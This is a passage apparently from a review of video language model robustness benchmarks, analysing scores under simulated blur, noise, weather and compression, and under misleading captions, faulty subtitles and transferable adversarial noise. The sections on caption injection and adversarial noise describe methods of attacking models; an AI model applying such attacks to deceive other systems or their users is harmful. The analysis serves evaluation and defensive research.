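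Yang and colleagues' claim is wrong about the composite for these models, since clean accuracy predicts the composite very well even among the open ones. The claim holds up better for RR. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash have the highest clean accuracy and the highest RRs, and without them the correlations fall to 0.55 and 0.43. With only 12 models, the 95% interval around 0.55 runs from about zero to 0.85. Clean accuracy separates the two commercial models from the rest, but it poorly predicts which open model will keep its answers.

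The scores can rank models differently, as they do for PLLaVA-13B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On faithfulness items, Qwen2.5-VL-7B is more accurate on clean video (0.531 against 0.458) but has a lower RR under evidence corruption (0.754 against 0.794) and under visual degradation (0.724 against 0.763). It still ranks higher on the composite, 0.574 to 0.523, because its TSS is 0.244 and PLLaVA-13B's is 0.012. It also keeps correct answers on a larger share of all questions under evidence corruption, about 40% against 36% (clean accuracy multiplied by RR).

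Even PLLaVA-13B's lead under evidence corruption depends on one operator, adversarial noise. Yang and colleagues computed that noise partly with the image encoder of Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model in the same family as Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Averaged over captions and subtitles alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B leads with 0.816 to PLLaVA-13B's 0.800.

The link between clean accuracy and RR is partly arithmetic. Consider the case of a model that knows the answers to some four-option questions, guesses the rest afresh in each run, and never loses an answer it knows. If its clean accuracy were 45.8%, lucky guesses would make up about 39% of its correct answers and its RR would be 0.70. At 78.4%, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on faithfulness items, lucky guesses would make up about 9% and RR would be 0.93. The weaker model would look less stable even though the alteration had not hurt either model. PLLaVA-13B, whose clean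 accuracy is 45.8%, scores above 0.70, so it probably repeats many of its guesses. Ok and colleagues found a related pattern when they reordered answer options. More accurate models changed their answers on far fewer questions (rank correlation −0.95), and the changes occurred mostly on questions where the model's two leading options were close in probability.

A second benchmark, *VisualTrust* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), further supports the claim, at least for strong models and misleading text. *VisualTrust* added a card with a false statement to each video and measured how many of a model's correct answers switched to the option that the statement supported. When the same card carried an accurate statement instead, almost no answers switched to that wrong option, so the false statement caused the switches, not the presence of a card.

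Across the 11 models tested, the correlation between accuracy without a claim and the switching rate was only about −0.3. Most of the models scored between 89% and 93% without a claim, a range too narrow for accuracy to predict much or to help in choosing between them. Seed 2.1 Pro was slightly more accurate than Gemini 3.5 Flash without a claim (93.4% against 92.5%), but the false claims switched 46.8% of its correct answers, compared with 26.5% of Gemini's.

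## Degrading the picture: noise, blur, compression, weather and darkness

Visual degradation makes the picture worse but doesn't change the correct answer, as long as a person can still see what happened. Researchers usually simulate the damage so they can ask the same questions about clean and damaged copies of the same clip. A model's results on simulated damage may not hold for video shot in real rain, and the evidence from GRAPE-Bench, which tests both kinds of damage, is mixed.

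### How testers damage a video

Gaussian noise imitates the grain of a cheap sensor or a dark room. The tester adds a random number to the red, green and blue values of every pixel,

$$x'_t = x_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2),$$

where $x_t$ is frame $t$ and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. The random numbers average zero, so the picture becomes grainier but not brighter or darker. Yang and colleagues add such noise to every frame in INFACT. They keep it weak enough for people to answer the questions, but don't publish a value for $\sigma$.

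Shrinking a frame may remove some of the noise before it reaches the encoder. In the GRAPE-Bench tests by He and colleagues, the model InternVL3.5 received each frame shrunk to 448 by 448 pixels. If the shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, each new pixel combines about ten pixels of a full high-definition frame, which cuts the noise to about a third. Shrinking can also erase small objects, such as a bottle.

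Motion blur imitates a camera that moves while the shutter is open. Yang and colleagues replace each pixel with an average of the pixels along a short line of random length and angle. This smears the whole frame equally. In real footage from a fixed shop camera, the man's hand would smear while the shelf behind him stayed sharp. The method of He and colleagues instead averages neighbouring frames under a simulated camera shake, so moving objects leave trails.

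Compression discards detail to make a file smaller. Common formats such as H.264 store a complete picture only occasionally and describe the frames in between as changes to it. At a low bitrate, fine texture disappears and fast movement breaks up into blocks. Yang and colleagues re-encode their videos at about 15% of the original bitrate, which reduces storage from 2.83 to 0.43 gigabytes. The resulting quality also depends on the original bitrate. At 15%, a video of 10 megabits per second drops to 1.5, which is often quite watchable, but a video of 1 megabit per second drops to only 0.15.

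Realistic weather depends on the layout of the scene. A standard formula for fog is

$$x' = x\,e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d}),$$

where $d$ is the distance to the object in each pixel, $\beta$ is the density of the fog and $A$ is its brightness. A nearby car stays visible while the far end of the street fades to grey. A uniform grey layer would leave distant objects too clear and near ones too faint.

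PVRBench, the benchmark in *Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?*, uses depth and scene content to place its damage. It has 12 types in four groups:

| Group | Types |
|---|---|
| Lighting | Dusk, night, overexposure, shadow |
| Camera motion | Shifting, zooming, rotating |
| Occlusion | Fixed objects, moving objects |
| Weather | Fog, rain, snow |

The damage develops consistently from frame to frame and suits the scene. In a driving clip, for example, rain appears as drops on the windscreen that bend the light. Every model receives the same damaged version of each clip.

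The paper's formula can't be the full procedure, though. It multiplies each frame by a mask that equals zero wherever the picture is undamaged, which would turn those areas black. Multiplying by numbers between 0 and 1 also can't brighten a frame, as fog and overexposure do. Anyone repeating the test would need the code.

### Damage that lasts from frame to frame

Many video benchmarks use corruptions from image benchmarks and apply them to each frame separately. Zhang and colleagues object that this neglects how real damage persists and moves. Their own video retrieval benchmark has 12 types of alteration at five severities. It applies the same noise pattern to every frame of a video, uses estimates of movement between frames to blur fast-moving areas more strongly, and compresses the video as a whole with H.264.

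The objection holds for damage that stays in place, such as a drop of water on the lens, which covers the same part of the picture throughout the clip. If a tester draws the drop in a new position in every frame, a model can find the hidden part of the scene in another frame, and the test becomes too easy. The objection also holds for data errors, because a damaged frame spoils the later frames that the decoder builds from it.

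Using the same noise pattern on every frame is harder to justify for sensor noise, because real grain changes from frame to frame. Noise drawn separately for each frame is more realistic, but it is also easier to overcome. Averaging 16 frames of a still scene reduces it to a quarter, whereas a shared pattern doesn't average out. Zhang and colleagues' version looks more like the effect of a dirty lens or a faulty sensor than the grain in footage shot in a dark room.

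Frame sampling limits how much a corruption's consistency over time matters. If a model receives 16 frames from a one-minute clip, they are 3.75 seconds apart, and a raindrop has left the picture by the next frame. The model therefore can't distinguish drops that fall smoothly from drops in random positions. Consistency matters mostly for damage that lasts longer than the gap between frames, such as fog, darkness, dirt on the lens or a van parked in front of the camera.

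### Noise, blur and compression in INFACT

The table shows the Resist Rate (RR), the share of originally correct answers that stay correct, for each of INFACT's three types of visual degradation. The averages and ranges cover all 14 models and come from Yang and colleagues' published scores.

| Operator | Faithfulness items, mean RR (range) | Factuality items, mean RR (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.810 (0.725 to 0.874) | 0.873 (0.723 to 0.947) |
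| Motion blur | 0.775 (0.612 to 0.892) | 0.801 (0.705 to 0.881) |
| Compression | 0.824 (0.759 to 0.942) | 0.824 (0.759 to 0.942) |

Motion blur did the most harm on average, making the models lose about a fifth of their correct answers. Human judges still gave the original answer on almost all the clips they checked, so very little of the loss happened because the evidence was too damaged to answer from. Some of the loss may be ordinary variation between runs.

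GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash did much better than the open models under compression, with RRs of 0.940 and 0.942 against an average of 0.805 for the open models. Under noise, the gap nearly disappeared. On faithfulness items, GPT-5.1 kept 80.1% of its correct answers, slightly less than the average open model.

Each of the 14 models has the same compression score, to three decimal places, in both groups of questions. The groups contain different videos, and under noise a single model's scores differ between them by as much as 0.134, so Yang and colleagues probably calculated one compression score per model from all the questions and printed it twice. If so, their results don't show whether compression affects one group more than the other. Their average for visual degradation also understates any difference between the groups, because a third of it is the same compression score in both.

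One possible reason for the higher noise scores on factuality items is that questions such as which city a video shows depend on large features that remain visible through grain. Another is that models answer more of these questions without using the footage. PLLaVA-13B, which probably repeats many of its guesses, has the highest noise score in the table, 0.947, but it answers only 41.0% of the factuality questions correctly on clean video and 27.9% with no video.

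### Relative drops and percentage points in PVRBench

PVRBench contains about 9,000 videos and 52,000 questions. Its clips come from two earlier benchmarks, one with 1,547 videos from real and simulated drones and the other with 288 videos of indoor spaces, so the total probably counts each clip about five times, perhaps once clean and once with each category of damage. The questions are about navigation and spatial relationships, such as where a drone should go next or how far away an object is.

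The paper gives drops in accuracy of 11% to 17% for commercial models and up to 35% for open ones. These are relative drops, meaning the loss divided by the clean accuracy. In percentage points they are about half as large:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on damaged video | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | 55% | 7 | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 51% | 8 | 14% |
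| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 44% | 9 | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57% | 45% | 12 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51% | 33% | 18 | 35% |

The largest drop is also the least certain, because a second table in the paper gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B an original accuracy of 43% rather than 51%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. From 43%, the drop to 33% would be 10 points, or 23%. All the models in the table are at least a generation behind the best current ones.

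Occlusion, where objects block the view, caused the lowest accuracy for every model tested without the paper's own training method. GPT-4o scored 47% under occlusion and between 50% and 54% under the other three groups of damage. Some of that loss may come from missing evidence rather than a fault in the models. A van that covers the only landmark removes the evidence needed to answer, whereas thin fog leaves it visible. When a question has a single correct option, the model gets no credit for recognising that the evidence is missing.

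Part of the drop could come from shuffled frames rather than damage to the picture. The formula that the paper cites for the benchmark's damage also puts the frames in random order. Shuffling is part of the paper's training method, but it is unclear whether the test clips are shuffled too. If they are, a wrong answer about a drone's route could come from the lost order of events rather than the rain.

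PVRBench also grades, from 0 to 5, the reasoning that models write before they answer. These grades fell by 10% to 14% for the commercial models and by up to 28% for open ones. GPT-4o graded all the reasoning, including its own, so its score of 3.39 deserves less weight than its accuracy.

### Twelve kinds of simulated damage in GRAPE-Bench

GRAPE-Bench has a synthetic set, made of videos that He and colleagues damaged themselves, and a set of real driving footage. The synthetic set contains 10,841 groups of three questions, and each group is about one damaged video. Clips from a collection of road accidents have simulated rain, snow, night or fog. Clips of daily life have one of eight other types of damage, including a wet lens, dirty glass, poor exposure and errors in the stored data.

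He et al. draw rain and snow as layers of particles that follow continuous paths, and they add haze and changes in light. The rain makes the road reflective, but the snow never settles on the ground. For night scenes, they dim the picture and add headlights, glare and sensor noise. They rely on general assumptions about the layout of a road rather than reconstructing the actual scene. For data errors, they damage the encoded file and then decode it, so the faults spread as they would in a real recording.

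Each video comes with three questions, each harder than the last. For one rainy clip, the first question is whether the car carrying the camera stopped for a red light, and the second is how a two-wheeled vehicle moved relative to its original lane. The third is how many vehicles were queuing on the left at the start, and 90% of the models got it wrong.

The hardest questions are often the least important to a driver. Claude Opus 5.5 rated the safety relevance of every question in the real-footage set from 0 to 100, and its average rating fell from 73.0 at the first level to 51.5 at the third. GPT-6 Sol gave higher ratings but ranked the questions in almost the same order. A model that misses more red lights than another can therefore still get a higher overall score if it is better at counting queues.

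He and colleagues screened the synthetic questions automatically. In one check, a model had to answer each question without the video or the options. This check can miss questions that a model can guess from the options, a common weakness in the benchmarks that Song and colleagues examined. A separate check on whether the wrong options are plausible should catch some of these.

All 23 open models lost accuracy on the damaged clips, by between 7.8 and 11.4 percentage points. As relative drops, the measure PVRBench uses, these are about 9% to 16%. The average loss varied widely between types of damage:

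| Damage | Clean accuracy | Damaged accuracy | Loss in points | Loss, first-level questions | Loss, third-level questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Driving clips** | | | | | |
| Snow | 70.9% | 61.4% | 9.5 | 13.9 | 6.7 |
| Rain | 72.0% | 63.2% | 8.9 | 12.2 | 7.0 |
| Fog | 72.3% | 63.6% | 8.7 | 11.4 | 7.2 |
| Night | 72.1% | 65.7% | 6.4 | 7.5 | 5.7 |
| **Daily-life clips** | | | | | |
| Obscured glass | 80.8% | 60.6% | 20.1 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
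| Defocus | 81.6% | 67.5% | 14.1 | 17.5 | 10.6 |
| Low bitrate | 80.6% | 69.6% | 11.0 | 13.6 | 8.5 |
| Wet lens | 82.1% | 71.5% | 10.6 | 12.3 | 8.3 |
| Underexposure | 80.7% | 71.1% | 9.6 | 11.8 | 7.4 |
| Motion blur | 80.6% | 73.5% | 7.1 | 7.8 | 5.6 |
| Overexposure | 81.6% | 75.9% | 5.7 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Data errors | 80.7% | 76.4% | 4.4 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

Obscured glass was the most harmful type of damage for all 23 models. Qwen3.5-9B lost 9.3 points on average across all types of damage but 19.3 behind obscured glass, so the average understates the loss for a camera behind a dirty window. The worst losses can be larger in specialised footage. *On the Robustness of Temporal Vision-Language Models for Surgical Endoscopy Videos* (2026) tested three models with six types of damage that occur in endoscopy, all at one high severity, and found that accuracy could collapse under the worst of them.

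The order of the table depends on how strongly the testers applied each type of damage. He and colleagues used a single strength for each type, as Yang and colleagues did. In GRAPE-Bench, compression lowered performance more than motion blur did, while the reverse was true in INFACT. The most likely reason is that INFACT used stronger blur or milder compression, although the videos, questions and models also differ. Neither benchmark can show which type of damage is worse in general.

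Testing each corruption at several strengths would show how quickly accuracy falls. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for still images, uses low, middle and high severities. Its main finding is that models are highly sensitive to spatial changes and to resampling (redrawing a picture at a different resolution). Neither INFACT nor GRAPE-Bench has an operator that changes only the resolution, although messaging apps often change the resolution of videos sent through them.

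First-level questions usually lost the most points. This doesn't prove damage affects simple judgements more, because models answer more of these questions correctly on clean video and so have more correct answers to lose.

The same problem complicates comparisons between models of different sizes. In the Qwen3.5 family, larger models lost a smaller share of their clean accuracy, with drops of 15.7%, 15.0%, 12.6%, 11.2% and 9.0% from the smallest model to the largest. Measured in points, though, the model with 0.8 billion parameters appears more robust than the one with 2 billion, because it lost 10.4 points and the larger model lost 11.3.

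### Driving footage from real bad weather

The real-footage set has 572 videos from existing collections of driving recordings: 190 in rain, 153 at night, 109 in snow, 100 in fog and 20 in other conditions. Annotators wrote or revised three questions for each video, 1,716 in all, and checked the answers against the footage. They left out clips they considered unsuitable. If these included recordings too dark or wet for a person to interpret, the set underrepresents the worst conditions.

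| Model | All real footage | Rain | Snow | Night | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 86.3% | 86.9% | 86.5% | 94.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.4% | 84.2% | 85.6% | 84.7% | 93.7% |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 85.4% | 83.7% | 83.2% | 83.9% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (open) | 83.2% | 81.9% | 81.7% | 82.4% | 89.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78.6% | 75.3% | 74.6% | 77.3% | 91.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.8% | 59.1% | 61.8% | 61.4% | 72.3% |

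With 1,716 questions, the top scores have margins of error of about 1.6 points either way, so the order of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 is uncertain. Kimi K3 beats Qwen3.8-Flash-Next overall but scores lower on first-level questions, 86.7% against 89.5%. A driver-assistance company might reasonably prefer Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

These scores do not measure how much the weather reduced accuracy, because no one filmed the same scenes in clear conditions for comparison. The high scores in fog may mean that fog does little harm, or that the foggy clips came with easier questions. He and colleagues ran the commercial models and Kimi K3 only on the real footage, so there are no simulated-damage scores for them.

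### Why the rankings reverse

A model that beats another in simulated weather can lose to it in real weather. Gemma 4-31B beat Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2-32B in all four simulated conditions and lost to it in all four real ones. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points. The figures for clean video come from adding the losses that He and colleagues reported back to the scores on the damaged clips.

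| Condition | Clean originals of the synthetic clips | Simulated weather | Real weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | +2.9 | +5.6 | −7.4 |
| Snow | +2.3 | +3.4 | −5.2 |
| Night | +3.9 | +6.9 | −7.0 |
| Fog | +3.3 | +7.0 | −5.3 |

Over the whole real-footage set, Gemma trails Cosmos-Reason2 by 6.3 points, far more than sampling error would explain. On the accident clips, Gemma already led before simulated weather was added. That accounts for about half of its lead in simulated weather, and the other half comes from its smaller losses once the weather was added. The two sets also differ in more than whether the weather is real, since one shows accidents and the other ordinary driving. Cosmos-Reason2 might be better at ordinary driving footage, or at the kind of questions the annotators wrote, and might lead by just as much in clear weather.

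He and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets differ in scenes and questions, and describe the reversal as a broader shift between them. Real weather may still play a part. For example, settled snow hides lane markings, which the simulated snow leaves visible.

The models also received different amounts of visual information. Cosmos-Reason2 took two frames per second, while Gemma took 32 frames regardless of clip length, so a 30-second clip would give Cosmos-Reason2 about 60 frames, nearly twice as many as Gemma. In a 15-second clip, Cosmos-Reason2 could receive up to about 840,000 pixels per frame, compared with about 200,000 for InternVL3.5-38B and MiniCPM-V 4.5. These are the other two models that, according to He and colleagues, swapped ranks with a Cosmos model. If the real clips are longer or sharper than the accident clips, the frame and resolution settings alone could favour Cosmos-Reason2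 on the real set.

The pattern extends to the other models. Of the 23 models, eight were limited to 32 frames. Seven of these ranked lower on real footage than they did by average score in simulated driving conditions, and the eighth was last in both rankings. Of the other 15, most of which sampled frames at a fixed rate, 11 ranked higher on real footage. Ten of those 15 are Qwen models, so the cause could be something else that the family has in common. Still, anyone comparing models on damaged video should first give them the same frames at the same resolution, or at least report the difference.

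Despite the reversals, the two rankings are similar, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Both have the same four Qwen models among the top five and Ovis2.5-2B last. Simulated weather thus seems good enough for ruling out weak models, but not for choosing between two that score within several points of each other. He and colleagues also found that training on the simulated clips improved one model's accuracy on the real ones, which suggests that the two kinds of footage share something useful.

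Isolating the effect of weather would require clear footage of the same kind as the real bad-weather clips. Researchers could film one stretch of road on clear and rainy days, add simulated rain to the clear recordings, and ask comparable questions about all three versions. If Cosmos-Reason2 led on all three, the type of footage would explain the reversal. If Gemma led on the clear and simulated clips and fell behind only in real rain, the explanation would be that simulated rain doesn't affect the models the way real rain does.

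## Adding misleading captions and adversarial noise

A false caption gives a video language model text that contradicts the footage of the bottle going into the bag, but leaves the footage itself intact. INFACT's evidence corruption mode tests such conflicts with injected captions and faulty subtitles, and also includes adversarial noise. Yang and colleagues score models under all three operators with the Resist Rate (RR), the share of originally correct answers that a model keeps.

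### What the three operators add

Caption injection overlays sentences on randomly chosen segments of the video. Four in five of these sentences are unrelated to the video. A language model, given the question and the correct answer, wrote the rest to mislead. For a video of someone opening a door, the caption might describe the person closing it. These targeted captions are probably more misleading than most false captions on real videos, because the people who write those don't know what a viewer will later ask.

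Yang and colleagues corrupt subtitles to imitate faulty speech recognition. They substitute, delete and insert characters in correct transcripts, and shift the subtitles by 0.5 to 2 seconds. Both changes are mild. A reader can still understand "the man opns his bag", whereas real speech recognition often replaces one word with another, such as "bag" with "back". The shift is also shorter than the 3.75 seconds between INFACT's sampled frames in a one-minute clip, so many frames would keep the same subtitle.

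Adversarial noise can look like faint grain, but an attacker calculates a small change to each pixel so that, together, the changes push the encoder's description of a frame away from what the frame shows. This calculation requires access to a model's internals, which outsiders don't have for commercial systems. However, noise computed on an open model sometimes works on these systems too, because different encoders learn to respond to similar features. In *CAVALRY-V*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used one small open model to compute noise that disrupted seven other models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, more than earlier attacks did. In video, an attacker who adds noise to only some frames may miss the ones that the model samples.

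Yang and colleagues computed their noise using the encoders of InternVL3-8B, Qwen3-VL-8B and VideoMAE. They describe the attack as made without access to the target model, but InternVL3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B are also among the 14 models they tested. On faithfulness items, Qwen3-VL-8B kept 67.6% of its correct answers under this noise, compared with an average of 77.5%. InternVL3-8B kept 77.7%, so direct access did not always make the attack stronger.

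### Results by operator

The table gives RR for six of the 14 models and the average for all of them.

| Model | Captions, faithfulness | Captions, factuality | Faulty subtitles, faithfulness | Faulty subtitles, factuality | Adversarial noise, faithfulness | Adversarial noise, factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 0.564 | 0.590 | 0.910 | 0.917 | 0.751 | 0.676 |
| ShareGPT4Video-8B | 0.688 | 0.519 | 0.894 | 0.883 | 0.719 | 0.715 |
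| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.659 | 0.575 | 0.973 | 0.968 | 0.630 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.718 | 0.641 | 0.975 | 0.963 | 0.809 | 0.809 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.823 | 0.814 | 0.958 | 0.963 | 0.856 | 0.901 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.914 | 0.839 | 0.962 | 0.969 | 0.886 | 0.917 |
| Mean of 14 models | 0.703 | 0.628 | 0.949 | 0.942 | 0.775 | 0.786 |

The models differed most in their response to misleading captions. On faithfulness items, VideoLLaMA2-7B lost 44% of its correct answers, while Gemini 3 Flash lost 9%. On factuality items, captions hurt each of the 14 models more than any other operator in the evidence corruption and visual degradation modes did.

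Faulty subtitles had little effect, and every model kept between 88% and 98% of its correct answers. Since INFACT has no second clean run, this result can serve as a rough control for ordinary variation between runs. InternVL3-8B kept 97.9% of its correct answers on faithfulness items with faulty subtitles, so it is unlikely to change much more than 2% of them between two identical runs. Ordinary variation therefore can't explain the 29% it lost under misleading captions.

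Adversarial noise was only a little more harmful than random noise on faithfulness items, with a mean RR of 0.775 against 0.810. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash kept more answers under adversarial noise than under random noise. Yang and colleagues don't publish the strength of either, so we can't tell which does more harm for the same amount of change to the pixels. Gemini's RR of 0.886 under adversarial noise comes from one attack computed on other models, and an attacker who tailored the noise to Gemini could do more damage.

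### Whether corrupted evidence hurts more than a poor picture

Yang and colleagues write that evidence corruption lowers RR more than visual degradation does, and suggest that misleading cues threaten stability more than a degraded picture does. Their scores support this on factuality items, where 13 of the 14 models have a lower average under evidence corruption and Gemini 3 Flash has the same average under both. On faithfulness items, however, eight of the 14 models, including both commercial ones, have a lower average under visual degradation. In four models the two averages are nearly equal, differing by less than 0.01.

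The faulty subtitles explain most of the disagreement. They count for a third of the evidence corruption average but barely affect the answers. The next table leaves them out of the average.

| Operators in the evidence corruption average | Mean RR, faithfulness | Models below their visual degradation average | Mean RR, factuality | Models below their visual degradation average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
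| All three | 0.809 | 6 of 14 | 0.785 | 13 of 14 |
| Captions and adversarial noise | 0.739 | 13 of 14 | 0.707 | 14 of 14 |
| Captions only | 0.703 | 13 of 14 | 0.628 | 14 of 14 |
| *For comparison: visual degradation* | *0.803* | | *0.833* | |

On faithfulness items, Gemini 3 Flash is the exception, with a slightly higher RR under captions than under visual degradation. For the other 13 models, the claim holds for captions but not for their category as a whole.

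The suggested explanation also fits only part of the category. Adversarial noise changes the picture but contains no false statement, so its effect isn't evidence that misleading text is especially harmful. The two text operators alone average 0.826 on faithfulness items, higher than the figure for visual degradation.

The strength of each operator matters here, as it does when comparing types of visual damage. For example, subtitles with wrong words instead of misspelled ones would probably lower the evidence corruption average.

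### What the 4:1 mix hides

Yang and colleagues report a single score for irrelevant and misleading captions together. If each altered video received one kind of caption, the score would be approximately

$$\text{RR}_{\text{cap}} = 0.8\,\text{RR}_{\text{irrelevant}} + 0.2\,\text{RR}_{\text{misleading}}.$$

A model that followed every misleading caption but was unaffected by irrelevant ones would still score 0.80. Gemini 3 Flash's overall loss of 8.6% on faithfulness items could therefore mean that it lost 43% of its correct answers when the caption was misleading.

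Dilution can't fully explain the open models' results, though. All 12 scored below 0.80 on both groups of questions, which misleading captions alone could not cause under this formula. Even if VideoLLaMA2-7B had lost every correct answer under misleading captions, it would still have had to lose about 30% under irrelevant ones. Perhaps any added sentence makes weak models less accurate. Or each video may have received several captions, so that more than a fifth of the videos contained a misleading one. With five captions per video, about two thirds would. Separate scores for the two kinds of caption would settle the question.

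*VisualTrust* isolates the effect of misleading captions. Zhu, Xu and colleagues tested 11 models and found that average accuracy was 90.1% without a caption, 98.5% with an accurate one and 51.9% with a misleading one. The misleading captions changed 42.8% of the originally correct answers to the option the caption supported and only 0.6% to any other wrong option.

*When Text Hijacks Vision* (Qi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) also tested Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the models in INFACT, on videos from three collections with contradictory text overlaid on every frame. The model answered 27.8%, 28.4% and 12.1% of the four-option questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better, scoring 72.8%, 60.1% and 61.9%. In INFACT, Qwen3-VL-8B kept 71.5% of its correct answers on faithfulness items under caption injection, which implies an accuracy of at least 40%. The questions differ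 between the two tests, so the gap in Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy isn't a direct measure of dilution, but dilution would produce a gap in the same direction.

How long a caption stays on screen also matters. INFACT places its captions on random segments, so a brief one can fall between two sampled frames and the model never sees it. *VisualTrust* times each caption to appear around the moment that shows whether it is true, and Qi and colleagues keep the text on screen throughout.

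### Why text can override the picture

A model might follow a caption because the text supplies stronger evidence than the picture, or because the model gives text too much weight. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separated these explanations using 2,765 questions about still images. They paired each image with a passage that supported a different answer, and measured how strongly four small open models preferred one answer to the other. Each model received both sources, then the image alone, the passage alone and neither. Barua and colleagues describe the result as

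$$s = \pi_0 + \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V.$$

Here $s$ is the log-odds that the model favours the passage's answer over the image's, and $\pi_0$ is the same quantity when the model receives neither source. The terms $e_T$ and $e_V$ measure how far the passage and the image each move those odds when presented alone. The weights $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ measure how much of that influence remains when the model receives both.

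With clean text and clear images, the passages supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the images. The model can read the answer directly in a passage but has to interpret an image. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave text somewhat more weight than images, but Qwen3.5-4B gave text only about 0.6 to 0.7 times as much weight as images.

Stronger evidence in the text can make it more influential than an image, even when the model gives images more weight. On photographs of real-world scenes, the passages gave Qwen3.5-4B 2.88 times as much evidence as the images, and the model gave text 0.675 times as much weight as images. The product is 1.94, so the passage had nearly twice the influence of the image. On scanned documents, the product was 0.95, so the two sources had nearly equal influence.

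To test the formula, Barua and colleagues fitted its weights on cases where they had blurred the image or scrambled the passage, but not both. When both were damaged, the formula accounted for 69% to 86% of the variation in the models' preferences. A rule that followed whichever source was more convincing on its own accounted for 45% to 61%. The models therefore seem to blend the two sources instead of choosing one. The largest of the four main models was small by current standards, and none of the tests used video.

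The same account would explain why some false captions work better than others on video. A caption can state in one frame that an attempt succeeded, while the visual evidence may be spread over several seconds, and the model receives only a few frames from that span. In *VisualTrust*, false claims about whether an event occurred or succeeded switched 72.1% of correct answers. Claims about visible attributes such as colour switched 27.5%, and claims about the subject of the whole video, which many frames show, switched 7.7%. Claims about order and timing fit this account less well, because they also depend on several moments but switched only 26.2%.

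### How an error persists once the model has accepted it

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and a false detail in an early step can affect everything after it. *Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 short videos and five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The questions asked what a person would be able to do or would do next. Each model had to continue a partly completed chain of reasoning, with one false detail planted in it, as if the model had written it itself. In the shop clip, the altered reasoning might begin "The man picks up a can".

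The false detail concerned an entity (a person or object), an attribute or a relation. GPT-4o generated plausible errors, and the researchers chose the one to which the tested model assigned the highest probability in that sentence. Another language model then classified each continuation. The table shows the range across the five models when the error was in the first step.

| Planted error | Accepted or justified the error | Reached a correct answer without mentioning it | Explicitly corrected it | Final answer correct |
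|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 76–92% | 7–22% | 0–3% | 28–50% |
| Attribute | 50–72% | 27–49% | 0–1% | 48–70% |
| Relation | 71–85% | 14–28% | 0–1% | 40–64% |

Explicit corrections never exceeded 7% for any model, type of error or step. Zhu, Liang and colleagues summarise this as successful self-correction in fewer than 10% of cases, but that figure leaves out cases where models silently returned to the correct facts. Models could also accept the error and still answer correctly. Keye-1.5-8B accepted the false entity in 92% of cases but scored 50% on the final question. Some errors probably didn't affect the answer. The accuracy score may also be lenient, since the paper describes it as pass@3, which usually counts a question as correct if any of three attempts succeeds.

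Accuracy was generally higher when the error came in the third step. The researchers attribute this to the correct text that had accumulated by then, which would mean the models were relying on text even when they answered correctly. But a late error also has fewer remaining steps to affect, so the result doesn't confirm this explanation.

Telling the models to look more carefully made little difference. Qwen2.5-VL-7B accepted 77% of false entities in the first step when instructed to attend to the surroundings and the people's actions, compared with 79% without the instruction.

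The reasoning that models wrote in *VisualTrust* suggests that misleading captions can enter a model's chain of reasoning in the same way as planted thoughts, although a model may have more reason to rely on a planted thought because it appears to be the model's own work. Zhu, Xu and colleagues examined 300 cases from three models in which a misleading caption had changed a correct answer. The written reasoning cited the caption as evidence in 274 of them, but did so in only 13 of another 300 cases where the answer had stayed correct.

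In 138 of the switched cases, the model's reasoning mentioned evidence against the caption, and in 119 of these it explained that evidence away. In one, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that an alarm on a phone screen was set for 07:05, while the caption gave 07:04. Its reasoning was that an alarm could start at 07:04 and still be ringing a minute later, and it answered 07:04. Written reasoning doesn't always reveal what caused an answer, but these cases at least show that the errors did not always come from failing to read the picture.

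### When a caption deserves trust

Following a caption is sometimes the right choice. *The Illusion of Grounding* (Basavaraj and Chandel, 2026) argues that a model should trust a clear document over an image it can barely make out, but should not disregard a clear image just because a document asserts the opposite.

Suppose the bottle is equally likely to have gone into the bag or back onto the shelf. A caption from a source that is right 95% of the time supports "shelf", which gives odds of 19 to 1 for the shelf. If the picture is so blurred that, on its own, it makes "bag" only 70% likely, the combined probability of "shelf" is about 89%. If the picture is clear and makes "bag" 99% likely, the combined probability of "bag" is about 84%. A caption from a source that is right only half the time should have no effect in either case. The calculation assumes that errors in the picture and the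 caption are independent.

Basavaraj and Chandel applied this kind of reasoning to four open models and 2,000 questions about still images. They measured how much weight each model gave to text relative to images when it received both, where a ratio of 1 would mean that the model combined them evenly. Two LLaVA models relied too much on text, with ratios of 1.32 and 1.23, while InternVL3 relied too little on it, with a ratio of 0.68. Qwen2-VL was close to even at 0.94.

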